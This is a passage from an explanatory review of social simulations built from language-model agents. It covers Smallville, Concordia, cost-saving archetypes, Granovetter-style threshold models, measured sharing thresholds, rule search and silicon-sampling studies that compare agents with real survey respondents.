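With a decay factor of 0.995 an hour, a memory takes about 138 hours to lose half its recency, nearly three times as long as the simulation ran, so the raw values hardly differ. Rescaling stretches them to the full range, which gives yesterday's conversation a recency of 0. If Isabella also had a two-day-old memory with middling importance and relevance, the same conversation would have a recency of 0.48. Park and colleagues note that there are many other ways to design the retrieval.

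An agent can give odd answers when the program retrieves only some of the relevant memories. Tom Moreno, who works with John, told an interviewer that he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there if it happened. The program had retrieved his memory of agreeing to talk at the party but not his memory of hearing about it.

### Reflection and planning

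The villagers were poor at drawing conclusions from observations alone. When asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, the student Klaus Mueller chose Wolfgang, the neighbour he saw most often, though they only met in passing. To fix this, Park and colleagues added reflections, general statements that the model writes about an agent's experiences.

An agent reflects when the importance ratings of its latest observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for insights, with the numbers of the entries that support them. One insight for Klaus was that he is dedicated to his research. The insights go into the memory stream, so later reflections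 can build on earlier ones. With reflections, Klaus chose to spend an hour with Maria, who also does research.

Planning keeps the agents' behaviour coherent over time. Given only Klaus's description and the time of day, the model had him eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1, though each answer was reasonable on its own. The program therefore prompts the model for a rough plan of the day in five to eight parts, then breaks it into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The program stores plans in the memory stream, and when an agent reacts to something, it rewrites the plan from that moment on.

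### How well Smallville worked

Park and colleagues first tested the agents individually by interviewing them at the end of the two simulated days. They asked the agents who they were, what they remembered and planned, how they would handle surprises such as a burning breakfast, and what they had concluded about other people. They interviewed four versions of each agent, one with the full design, one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one without access to the memory stream. A paid worker who had watched a replay of the agent's life wrote a fifth set of answers, and 100 people ranked the five answers by how believable they were.

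The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which Xbox Live has used to rank players. The full design scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, 23.0 for the paid workers and 21.2 without any memory. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the full design would be ranked above the version without reflections about 69% of the time and above the version without memory about 93% of the time.

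The researchers removed parts of the design only for the interview, so all four versions used the memories that the full design had built up. They think this understates the differences between versions, because agents without reflection would have spent the two days differently. The paid workers were a weak comparison, and the researchers had to replace the answers of four of the 25. The judges rated only how believable the answers were, and an agent can be believable without behaving as a real person in its position would.

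The second test covered the whole village. At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, eight of the 25 villagers knew about Sam and thirteen knew about the party. The researchers traced every claim of knowledge to a conversation in the agent's memory.

They also asked each villager about every other villager and measured network density, the share of possible pairs who know of each other:

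density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

Here E is the number of pairs who know of each other, and V is the number of villagers. The 25 villagers form 300 possible pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to about 222. The villagers made up six of their 453 answers about other villagers.

Twelve villagers heard about Isabella's party, and five came. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, while four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

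The spread of news was emergent in the same sense as the segregated blocks in Schelling's model, because nobody wrote a rule for it. However, this was a single run, and the researchers had no data on how quickly news travels among 25 real neighbours. Network density could hardly have fallen, since the agents share one small village and keep a record of everyone they meet. The researchers also helped bring about the party by giving Isabella the intention to hold it and giving Maria the crush on Klaus that led her to invite him.

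### Concordia and its game master

In Smallville, ordinary code runs most of the environment, and the model fills in details such as the state of the coffee machine. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a software library that gives the model a much larger role. Concordia borrows from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players describe what their characters try to do and a game master tells them what happens. In Concordia, the game master is a second kind of agent, also driven by a language model.

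The ordinary agents are made of components, each of which maintains a text description of one aspect of the agent, such as its plan or its finances. Some components call the language model, and others run ordinary code. A hunger component, for example, can count calories, which Smallville does not do. The design follows the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's theory that people act by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation.

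An agent only states what it is trying to do, and the game master decides what comes of it. In simplified notation:

aₜ ~ p( · | zₜ)

eₜ ~ p( · | wₜ, aₜ)

Here p is the language model, and "~" means a random draw from its probabilities. The attempted action aₜ depends on zₜ, the text from the agent's components. The event eₜ depends on the attempt and on wₜ, the text from the game master's components, which describe the state of the world. If Alice tries to go shopping, the event might be that she reaches the shop and meets Bob. The game master then determines which agents noticed the event and sends them a description of it.

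Since the outcome is also a random draw, the same attempt in the same situation can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Concordia limits this with grounded variables, quantities such as money or votes that ordinary code tracks. If Alice has 30 coins and offers 50 for a lobster, the game master can check her balance and tell her the purchase failed. Anything an experiment is meant to measure should probably be a grounded variable, because otherwise the result depends on what the model generates as a plausible story.

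The game master normally goes through the agents in random order and moves the clock either after each turn or once everyone has acted. Running all the turns at once is faster, but the developers warn that it often causes inconsistencies. For instance, two shoppers might both buy the last loaf. One game master can also hand over to another. In a simulated fishing village, one could run daily life on an hourly clock and another could run the fishing on a faster one.

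*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the library. The designer can leave an outcome to the model, fix it in code or choose something in between. An agent can also stand for a company or a court. Agents can take turns as in a conversation, act at the same time as in a market, or act at any time as on social media. The library serves both people who want realistic simulations and people who want good stories. These aims can conflict, because a game master that steers events towards a satisfying ending would spoil an experiment.

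### Why the cost grows

If each agent needs one model call per step, N agents and T steps need N × T calls. Smallville often needs more than one call per agent per step, because it uses separate prompts to rate memories, decide on reactions and write dialogue. Simulating two days for its 25 villagers took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars at 2023 prices. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, ran an opinion simulation with ten million much simpler agents for eight rounds. At one call per agent per round, it took 80 million calls and nine and a half days.

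Running a model on one's own hardware avoids the fee per call, but large simulations can still be slow. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GenSim*, ran 100,000 agents on eight graphics processors with a small model, Llama 3 8B. One round of a simulated job market took 4.3 hours, so a year of weekly rounds would take more than nine days. Their platform can also generate a whole conversation in one call, with the model playing both speakers, rather than one call per turn. This takes less computation, but the prompt then contains what both people know, which makes it harder to simulate a secret or a misunderstanding.

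The cost also limits what researchers can learn from a simulation. As *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out, modellers using rule-based agents can often run many repeats and variations on ordinary processors. One run with 1,000 language-model agents over 50 steps needs 50,000 calls, and trying ten versions of the design with 30 repeats each would take 15 million. A research group with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger population and the extra runs it needs to check whether a result was due to chance.

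A simulation can save computation by calling the language model less often. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that OASIS, a platform for up to a million agents, keeps some agents inactive at any time and handles some actions without the model. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a system that reuses the answers to repeated prompts and trains small models to imitate a large one on routine decisions.

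### One call for many agents

Another way is to use one model call for many similar agents. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, which simulates New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic with 8.4 million agents. Their prompt gives a person's age, gender, area and income, the number of new local cases, the months since the pandemic began and any government stimulus payment. The model then answers yes or no to whether the person will stay at home and whether they will work. Because the prompt contains so little about each person, thousands of people share the same one.

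The researchers call each such combination an archetype. They ask the model each question several times per archetype and treat the share of yes answers as a probability. Each member of the group makes a separate random draw with that probability. If two of three answers are yes for a group of 10,000 people, about 6,667 of them go to work. With K archetypes, A possible actions and M repeats, a step takes K × A × M calls, however many people there are. In *Large Population Models* (2025), which uses the same method, agents can change groups during a run. In New York, 400 calls covered one weekly decision for the whole city, or one call for every 21,000 people.

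Chopra and colleagues then compared three kinds of agents. They fitted each version to New York's infection and unemployment figures and tested its forecasts on later data, using mean squared error (lower is better). The versions that used a language model could make 300 calls per step.

| Agents | People simulated | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of calls per group | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
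| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One call per person | 300, scaled up to the city | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The grouped agents did best, with a typical error on infections about five and a half times smaller than that of the hand-written rules. This supports letting behaviour respond to events, because the rules did not let people grow tired of staying at home. It is weaker evidence about how much accuracy grouping loses, because the simulation with individual calls also used only 300 agents to represent a city. Measuring that loss would have taken 8.4 million separate calls per decision, and the researchers did not run that version.

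The results were more mixed in a separate test against official employment data, where the grouped agents' willingness to work rose and fell with the real figures in only three of the city's five boroughs. The researchers also acknowledge possible data leakage, since the model, GPT-3.5, may have learned from its training text how the pandemic went.

Grouping also loses some of the differences between people. With three repeats, the estimated probability can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. If the model's true probability of answering yes is one half, all three answers will agree one time in four, and all 10,000 members of the group will then do the same thing. With individual calls, the number going to work would almost always be close to 5,000. Chopra and colleagues found that more repeats improved the results considerably with GPT-3.5.

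The method also works only while prompts stay short and general. Six age bands, two genders, five boroughs and five income bands make 300 groups. Adding each person's last five yes-or-no decisions would multiply that by 32, to 9,600 groups. If each agent had a memory stream like Smallville's, no two agents would share a group.

Xu and colleagues group agents more flexibly, by their position in the network, their current opinion, their resistance to changing it and what they are hearing from their neighbours. They then make one model call for each group. They had noticed that in a simulation of 50 agents with separate calls, about 80% of the agents followed one of nine patterns of opinion change. Across several existing simulators, their system cut the text processed by 40% to 90%.

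Zheng and colleagues could measure the loss because they also ran the full simulation of ten million agents. The agents hear about a fictional chemical attack on a subway and choose among five responses in each round. The reduced version calls the model for selected agents and infers everyone else's choice from the most similar selected agents. It also makes separate calls for the most unusual agents, whose choices the averaging would otherwise hide, and checks a sample of the inferred choices to correct the totals. The reduced version needed about 210,000 calls instead of 80 million.

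The final distribution of choices was fairly close to that of the full simulation, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.094 (0 means the distributions are identical). But only 54% of individual agents ended with the same choice as in the full run. This may be good enough for a study that needs only the totals. It is a serious problem for a study of how an opinion travelled from agent to agent, since nearly half the agents along the way may have held a different view.

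## What changes when behaviour is learned from text instead of written as rules?

Sugarscape and Smallville run on much the same loop, but a few lines of code choose each agent's action in Sugarscape, while a language model does so in Smallville. This difference changes what a researcher can read, adjust and repeat.

### A rule and a draw

In a rule-defined simulation, the modeller writes the decision as a function:

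a = f(s, θ)

Here s is the agent's state, including what it can see, θ is the set of parameters the modeller chooses, and a is the resulting action. If chance plays a part, the function also takes a random number.

Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products spread reduces to one such function. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes its agent-based version. In each step, often a year, the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for everyone who has not yet bought the product. A person buys it if the first number is below p, which represents advertising, or if the second is below q multiplied by the share of their neighbours who already own it. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, someone with four owners among ten neighbours has a 6.9% chance of buying (1 − 0.99 × 0.94). Doubling q raises this to 12.9%.

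A language-model agent's action is a draw from a probability distribution:

a ~ P( · | persona, memory, observation; w )

P is the model's probability for each possible reply, given a prompt containing the persona, the retrieved memories and the current observation. The network's weights, w, are the values that training adjusted.

Both kinds of agent can involve chance, since Bass's buyers also depend on random numbers. Both are also mathematical functions, because a computer calculates P just as it calculates f. But Bass's function has two parameters whose meanings a marketing manager would recognise, and one of them is the strength of word of mouth. A language model can have billions of weights, and no single weight represents that strength.

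In the Bass model, a researcher can find out why a particular buyer bought the product by comparing the two random numbers with p and q. With a language-model agent, the researcher can read the prompt and the reply, and can ask the agent for its reasons. But the answer is more text from the same model, and it may have little to do with what caused the choice.

Adjusting the behaviour is harder too. A modeller who doubles q knows that word of mouth is twice as strong and that nothing else has changed. Adding "you trust your friends" to a persona might strengthen word of mouth a little or a lot, and it might also make the agent trust advertisements more.

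A saved seed makes it easy to repeat a run when behaviour is written as rules, but repeating a run with a language model depends on who controls the model. One group that needed exact repeats, discussed below, used a small model and controlled its every setting. Another group ran two experiments at different times with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and got a different version of the model in each.

In return, a language-model agent can respond to things the modeller never listed, such as news that the product's battery catches fire. Bass's buyers would carry on as before, because neither p nor q depends on such news.

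### Granovetter's crowd

Sometimes a great deal depends on the exact form of a rule. The classic demonstration is Granovetter's (1978) *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, which takes Schelling's idea that people act once enough others have acted and applies it to joining a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they do. At that point the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, which fall as the riot grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. In the notation above, a person joins if n ≥ T, where n is the number of people already rioting and T is the person's threshold.

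Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the next. If F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or less, the size of the riot follows

n(t+1) = F(n(t))

In this crowd F(n) = n + 1, so the riot grows by one person per step until all 100 have joined.

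Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with a second person whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody else now has a threshold of 1 or less, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ by only one person.

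Because the rule is explicit, people can also analyse it without running a simulation. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) solves the model for a crowd with one instigator, including the case where the riot dies at once because too few people have low thresholds.

An explicit rule also lets a critic change one assumption and see what happens. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned the assumption that people know exactly when their threshold is met. In their version, a person joins with probability

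p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where L is the percentage of the crowd already rioting and m sets how sharply the person responds. They also let rioters go home again. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter joins with a probability of 45% at each step, so the missing person with threshold 1 hardly matters.

Macy and Evtushenko drew thresholds for crowds of 100 from a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, which Granovetter had found to be on the boundary between failed and successful riots. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the riots drew in nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the noisy rule, practically all of them drew in everyone within 25 steps, so a little randomness in each person made the crowd more predictable. In crowds less inclined to riot, noise made the outcome harder to predict, because it occasionally produced an instigator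 where the thresholds alone provided too few.

Language-model agents have this sort of noise from the start. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of them stand in the square and that each joins with a probability of 0.01 when nobody else has. If the program asks each agent once, the chance that no one starts is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The same crowd, with the same personas and prompts, therefore stays quiet in some runs and produces at least one rioter in others. If the program asks everyone three times, the chance of a quiet square falls to about 5%, whereas a person with a fixed threshold gives the same answer each time.

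### Measuring a threshold that nobody wrote

A language-model agent's threshold for joining a riot is not written in code, so a researcher has to estimate it by prompting the model. For each persona, the researcher describes the square with no rioters, then with one, and so on up to 99, and asks many times at each number whether the person joins. At 200 prompts per number, that takes 20,000 prompts per persona, or two million for a crowd of 100 different people. The share of answers in which the person joins forms a curve, and the researcher can take the number of rioters at which it passes one half as the threshold.

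When researchers run a model themselves and the answer is a single word, they can read the probability of "yes" directly from the network. This shortcut fails when the agent writes out its thoughts first, because many different texts can end in "yes".

The probability of a rare answer is hard to estimate by questioning an agent repeatedly. If an agent's true probability of starting a riot is 0.01, 200 questions will produce no "yes" about 13% of the time. This matters because small differences in that probability greatly change the outcome. At a probability of 0.005, no riot starts in the square in 61% of runs, compared with only 13% at 0.02. Estimating the probability to within 0.002 would take roughly 9,500 questions at a single crowd size.

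In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) made this kind of measurement for social media posts. They used Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, because it gave them full control and made every measurement reproducible. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then answered yes or no to sharing it too. They tested 147 different numbers of followed accounts, up to 155, and asked the question 200 times for every possible count of shares at each number. This took more than two million questions for each of four posts.

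No fixed number or fraction of sharing contacts determined whether an agent shared a post. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Content mattered most when an agent had few contacts. With one sharer among three contacts, the agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" with a probability of 0.82, and each of the other posts with a probability of 0.23 or less.

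How often the program asks turned out to matter here as well. Baumann and Starnini's program asks an agent again each time another contact shares the post. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing when m of k contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each of ten requests ends up sharing 65% of the time. Baumann and Starnini point out that this is equivalent to each agent drawing a hidden threshold once, at the start, from a distribution given by F. This brings back Granovetter's thresholds, except that they are redrawn at random in every run.

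They then replaced the language model with a table of the measured probabilities and reran the same networks of 1,000 agents. The posts spread almost exactly as they had with the model, including the point at which a post suddenly reached most of the network, though two posts spread slightly earlier with the real model. When they averaged the table over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions went wrong. For the gun post on a sparse network, the averaged table missed a cascade and underestimated the final number of sharers by up to half the population.

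The agreement with the full table is expected, as Baumann and Starnini say. Their agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers, so the table contains everything that can affect a decision. For agents like these, the learned behaviour is a rule that the researchers measured instead of inventing. Nobody could fill in such a table for the villagers of Smallville, because their memory streams make every prompt different.

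Researchers can also infer thresholds from agents' choices. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) gave five language models the same choices between energy policies or between messaging apps that human volunteers had faced in an earlier study. Each option had features such as its cost and the share of other people who already backed it. From the choices, they estimated how much each feature affected the models' decisions. Suppose an option with no supporters has appeal V, keeping things as they are has appeal V₀, and each extra point of support adds β. The agent then switches once support passes (V₀ − V)/β.

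In both tasks, all five models had lower thresholds than the volunteers they were impersonating. A modeller who simulates a crowd with such agents therefore unintentionally creates one that follows others more readily than a human crowd would.

### Induction and deduction

In 1999, Epstein wanted a new word for his approach because neither "induction" nor "deduction" fit it. He used "induction" to mean collecting data on whole economies and estimating how one total moves with another, as many economists do, whereas an agent-based model starts from individuals. He used "deduction" to mean deriving an observation from more general statements, such as deriving from Newton's laws that a heavy and a light object dropped from the Tower of Pisa land together.

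Each run of a rule-defined model in Epstein's approach is a deduction. For any program and input, one can write a logical sentence that is valid exactly when the program finishes on that input. A run therefore amounts to a proof that agents with given rules and a given random seed end up in a particular state. Repeating the run with many seeds gives what he called a "distribution of theorems". But not every deduction generates a pattern, since a proof can show that an equilibrium exists without giving any way of reaching it. Epstein borrowed the word "generative" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who looked for small systems of rules that could produce the sentences of a language.

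Language models bring back induction in a form that Epstein was not discussing. They learn from examples of what people wrote to assign probabilities to what comes next, including in situations that no one wrote about. They generalise from individual pieces of writing, not national totals. The agents' behaviour is thus generated inductively, but their environment is usually still defined by rules. In Baumann and Starnini's study, ordinary code determines who follows whom and which agent is asked and when, and it prevents agents from taking back a shared post.

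A run with language-model agents is still a deduction. Once the weights, prompts and random draws are fixed, the computer is executing a program, so Epstein's argument applies as before, and the run proves something about that particular network in that setup. But its premises now include billions of weights, which nobody can dispute in the way they can dispute Schelling's premise. His premise, that a person wants at least half of their neighbours to be like them, is short and clear enough for a critic to object that real people are not like that.

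Critics can instead ask researchers to compare the model's behaviour with that of people, as Argyle and colleagues call for. If the two match, researchers can argue by induction that the model will also behave like people in cases where no human answers exist, but the argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the cases. A study may therefore combine a strict deduction inside the computer with a looser inference about whether its premises describe real people.

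### Has the modeller really imposed no rules?

One standard criticism of older models, Larooij and Törnberg write, is that they often reflect the modeller's assumptions more than real behaviour. According to an article from Bocconi University in Milan, researchers who write decision rules can build in their own bias or agenda, and language-model agents offer a chance to replace such ad hoc rules with autonomous behaviour.

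Mistral 7B shared a post when 20 out of 100 people had shared it but ignored it when two out of ten had, although nobody had written that rule. The researchers found this by asking the model. A modeller who assumed that agents share at a fixed fraction would have got it wrong.

But the prompt in that study also told each agent to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. An agent with a different goal, such as sharing only what it believes, might respond quite differently to the same counts. The wording of the material matters too. For most numbers of contacts, "Migration must be stopped" needed more sharers than "Migration must be limited" to be equally likely to spread. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) likewise treats a claim's wording as setting a threshold for an agent's answer before the agent has read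 any messages from the others.

A persona can come close to being a rule. Describing an agent as "a cautious man who dislikes trouble" in effect gives him a high threshold for joining in, so a modeller who writes 100 personas has largely chosen the distribution of thresholds on which Granovetter's result depends.

Developers also shape behaviour by training models to be helpful and harmless. A model that has learned to steer away from violence might give its simulated rioters a low probability of breaking a window at any crowd size. The researchers would then be studying a company's policy for its chatbot. Argyle and colleagues noted that this training also tends to make answers less varied, which can affect whether a riot starts. If all 100 people in the square have a threshold of 50, the average is about the same as in Granovetter's first crowd, but nobody starts rioting.

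Zeng and colleagues describe how a modeller ends up adding rules back while building such a simulation. In a thought experiment, they convert the Bass model into a society of 100 language-model agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. One step of the model represents a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so one chat has to represent a year of contact. The two might talk about the weather, or never stop talking, so the modeller limits the number of turns and tells them to discuss the product. The agents then have to decide whether to buy it. If the prompt gives them criteria, such as how many friends own one and whether the price is low enough, the conversation is unnecessary and the modeller has rebuilt the Bass rule at great expense. If it doesn't, the modeller has to add a memory and an instruction to decide on the basis of past conversations.

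Each fix is reasonable, but each removes some of the spontaneity that was the reason for using a language model. Zeng and colleagues did not build this simulation, so their example shows what modellers may be tempted to do, not how often they do it. A version of their third problem does appear in Baumann and Starnini's design, where an agent receives two numbers and never talks to anyone.

So the claim that nobody has imposed a rule holds only for the last step, from a finished prompt to an action.

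### Searching for rules

Researchers who find hand-written rules arbitrary can have a computer search for rules instead, which is the idea behind inverse generative social science. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2023) sets out the steps.

The modeller specifies the target, the building blocks (such as "share of like neighbours" or "distance from home") and the ways they may combine (such as multiplication or "if–then"). The computer assembles many candidate rules, runs a simulation with each and scores how close the result comes to the target. It then discards the worst rules, alters and recombines the best, and repeats the process until it reaches a limit the modeller has set.

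In one study that Epstein discusses, Gunaratne and colleagues used Schelling's setting but asked for mixed neighbourhoods. The best rule scored a place as

−(tendency to move) / (share of like neighbours)

and reached 0.305 on a measure of mixing whose maximum is about 0.333. Schelling's preference on its own scored 0.061. The winning rule is shorter than the runner-up, which scored 0.226. It is also odd, because a higher share of like neighbours still makes a place more attractive, and yet the population mixes. Epstein admits that he doesn't find it intuitive.

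The search can also produce a complicated rule. In a study of drinking in New York State, the rule that best matched the historical figures contained square roots nested three deep. Of the eight rules that Epstein lists, the simplest, in which people respond only to the pleasure of drinking, fitted worst. A formula with nested square roots is still easier to examine than a neural network, since anyone can change one term and run it again. But the match with the target is no evidence for such a rule, because the rule was chosen to produce that match, as any calibrated setting is.

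Language models can also help to write the rules. In Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, the model proposes variables and decision rules before the simulation starts, people inspect and revise them, and ordinary code then runs the result. As a test, they described Schelling's problem and compared the model's rule with his. Schelling's people look only at their neighbours. The generated rule has each person compute

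signal = α × (share of like neighbours) + (1 − α) × (share of empty squares nearby)

and move if the signal falls below their preference for similar surroundings. The simulation produced clusters much like Schelling's.

The extra term seems to alter the core mechanism, although Tang and Törnberg say it only makes a hidden assumption explicit. If α is 0.5 and the preference is 0.25, someone with one like neighbour out of five and three empty squares among the eight around them gets a signal of 0.29 and stays. Counting only neighbours, the figure would be 0.2 and they would leave. Empty squares now make people content, which was not part of Schelling's rule. One line of arithmetic is enough to notice this, but with a language model inside each agent, there would have been no formula to check. Tang and Törnberg also acknowledge that their model may have reproduced Schelling's work from its training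 text, so they added a second test on a less established topic.

### Giving only some decisions to a language model

A hybrid model uses a language model for some decisions and written rules for the rest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI companies compete. Language models make the decisions of institutions, such as how a company divides its budget between research, safety and product work, whether a regulator steps in, and where an investor puts its funds. Written rules control the test scores, the market, and the 51 groups of customers who choose between companies. When benchmark questions were kept secret, the gap between a product's scores and its customers' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks and widened on a few.

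This division of labour is sensible because an investment committee reads reports and argues about them, which is hard to express as a formula, while a customer's switching decision is easier to reduce to one. It also keeps the cost down. The group can also replace the language model with simple written strategies and rerun everything. They use these cheaper runs for statistics, and the language-model runs mainly to read the reasoning behind the choices and to check that the results agree in direction.

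*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares language-model agents with rule-based agents in the same resource game, and states a limit of such comparisons. The researchers could match the environment but not the behaviour, because numbers set the rule-based agents' preferences for producing and attacking, while a prompt sets those of the language-model agents. If the two societies turn out differently, it may be because one uses language, or because the numbers and the prompt gave the agents different preferences.

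### Simplicity and realism

Modellers have long argued about how much detail an agent should have. Those who favour simple agents argue that they let a researcher trace a result to its cause. Granovetter gave each of his 100 people a single number, which is why he could show that one missing person stops a riot. If he had also given them personalities, memories and conversations, the riot might have failed for many other reasons. Zeng and colleagues argue that language-model agents are too detailed for this kind of work, because pages of plausible talk obscure the system-level pattern, yet too artificial to stand in for real people.

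Simple rules are also good for imagining worlds that have never existed. As *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) explains, a system of rules can in theory cover every possibility the rules allow, likely or not, while a learned system depends on what its training data covered. With rules, a modeller can double the thresholds in a simulated crowd and see what happens. A language model may have no text to draw on about such a crowd, but it will still produce output.

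Simple agents can also fit the facts well. Epstein and Axtell best matched the ages at which Americans retire with a model in which 10% of agents calculate the ideal date, 5% pick one at random and 85% copy the people they know.

One argument for realistic agents is that a simplification can decide a model's result. In 1983 Granovetter and Soong defended fixed thresholds as a convenience that kept the mathematics manageable. Macy and Evtushenko made the agents more realistic by letting them hesitate or act on impulse, and their results suggest that much of the unpredictability of crowds in threshold models came from the fixed thresholds.

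Rules also leave out whatever the modeller could not put into a variable, such as tacit norms and the meaning of what people say to one another. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* suggests that learned systems may capture tacit norms more easily. A rule that counts how many people shared a post treats a post about guns the same as one about migration. Granovetter said he did not try to explain where people's thresholds for joining a riot come from. A language model at least gives an answer that depends on what the riot is about.

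Zeng and colleagues would reserve language-model agents for cases where wording and meaning are central, the interaction takes place in real time, the characters stay much the same and an emergent pattern is not the main interest. The last condition would exclude most of generative social science, and Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that it is too strict. They found a clear emergent pattern in a population of language-model agents and could predict when it would occur. But they did this by limiting what each agent saw to one post and two numbers, so their agents were about as simple as Granovetter's except in how they responded.

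Their measurements also give a more specific idea of where realism matters. Agents with few contacts responded very differently to the four posts, while agents with many responded similarly to all of them. If that holds for other models and topics, a rule that ignores content would do little harm in a dense network, where the influence of many contacts outweighs a post's content. Modellers would still need agents that can read posts in a sparse network, where a single friend's post can be enough to influence someone.

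## Do the simulated individuals behave like real people?

Researchers can test language-model agents one at a time before putting them into a simulated society. They describe a real person to the model, ask it questions that the person has already answered, and compare the answers. The test might count as a success if each agent answers as its own counterpart did, or if a thousand agents together produce the right percentages, even when many of them answer differently from the people they represent. The early studies mostly checked the percentages.

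### Silicon samples and simulated shoppers

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called their method "silicon sampling". It tries to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. A model's overall estimate of how people vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote for the Republican candidate and B is a backstory, a first-person description of someone's age, race, politics and so on. The sum runs over all backstories. P(B) is how common each backstory is. In the raw model, it reflects the training text. Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with the backstories of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters.

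Suppose a model gives Republicans a 90% chance of voting Republican and everyone else a 5% chance. If Republicans wrote 30% of the training text, the raw estimate of the Republican vote is 30.5%. If they make up 45% of the survey sample, weighting the two groups by their survey shares raises the estimate to about 43%. This correction only works if the model's estimate for each group is accurate.

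"Out of One, Many" gave GPT-3 backstories based on real survey respondents and measured the probability that it would complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. The simulated Republican share for 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the respondents. For 2016 it was 43.2% against 47.7%, and for 2020, after GPT-3's training text ended, 47.2% against 41.2%. When each probability was converted into a single vote, that vote matched the respondent's own 85% to 89% of the time. Party loyalty probably accounts for much of this, because the backstories included the respondent's party. The match was 97% for strong partisans, but for independents who leaned towards neither party it was 53% in 2020, about the same as chance.

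In another test, GPT-3 wrote four words describing each party as a given respondent might. Judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists.

In a 2023 working paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, the economist John Horton ran GPT-3 through well-known economic experiments. In one, people judge whether a hardware store may fairly raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. Horton varied the new price and the simulated judge's politics, and the answers shifted with both. In another, a player divides money with someone else. Horton told the model that it cared about fairness, about the total payout or only about itself. The most capable version of GPT-3 chose accordingly, while the choices of the smaller versions hardly changed.

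*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) found that larger models reproduced classic experiments more faithfully. It changed the details of three of its four experiments because a model may have been trained on descriptions of the originals. This kind of data leakage is a problem for all the early work, since famous experiments are the ones most often described in print.

### Interviewing 1,052 people

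Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville project, then led *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study that compared agents with specific people. An AI interviewer held a two-hour spoken interview with each of 1,052 American adults. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, which ranged from "Tell me the story of your life" to views on race and policing, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To create each agent, the researchers put a participant's whole transcript into the prompt and instructed GPT-4o to imitate that person.

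Participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. This second round shows how consistent each person's answers and behavior are over time.

The study's best-known result is that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants. This does not mean that they got 85% of the answers right. On average, an agent gave the same survey answer as its counterpart 68.85% of the time, or on about 122 of the 177 questions. Participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, or on about 144. The 85% is the ratio:

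0.6885 / 0.8125 ≈ 0.85

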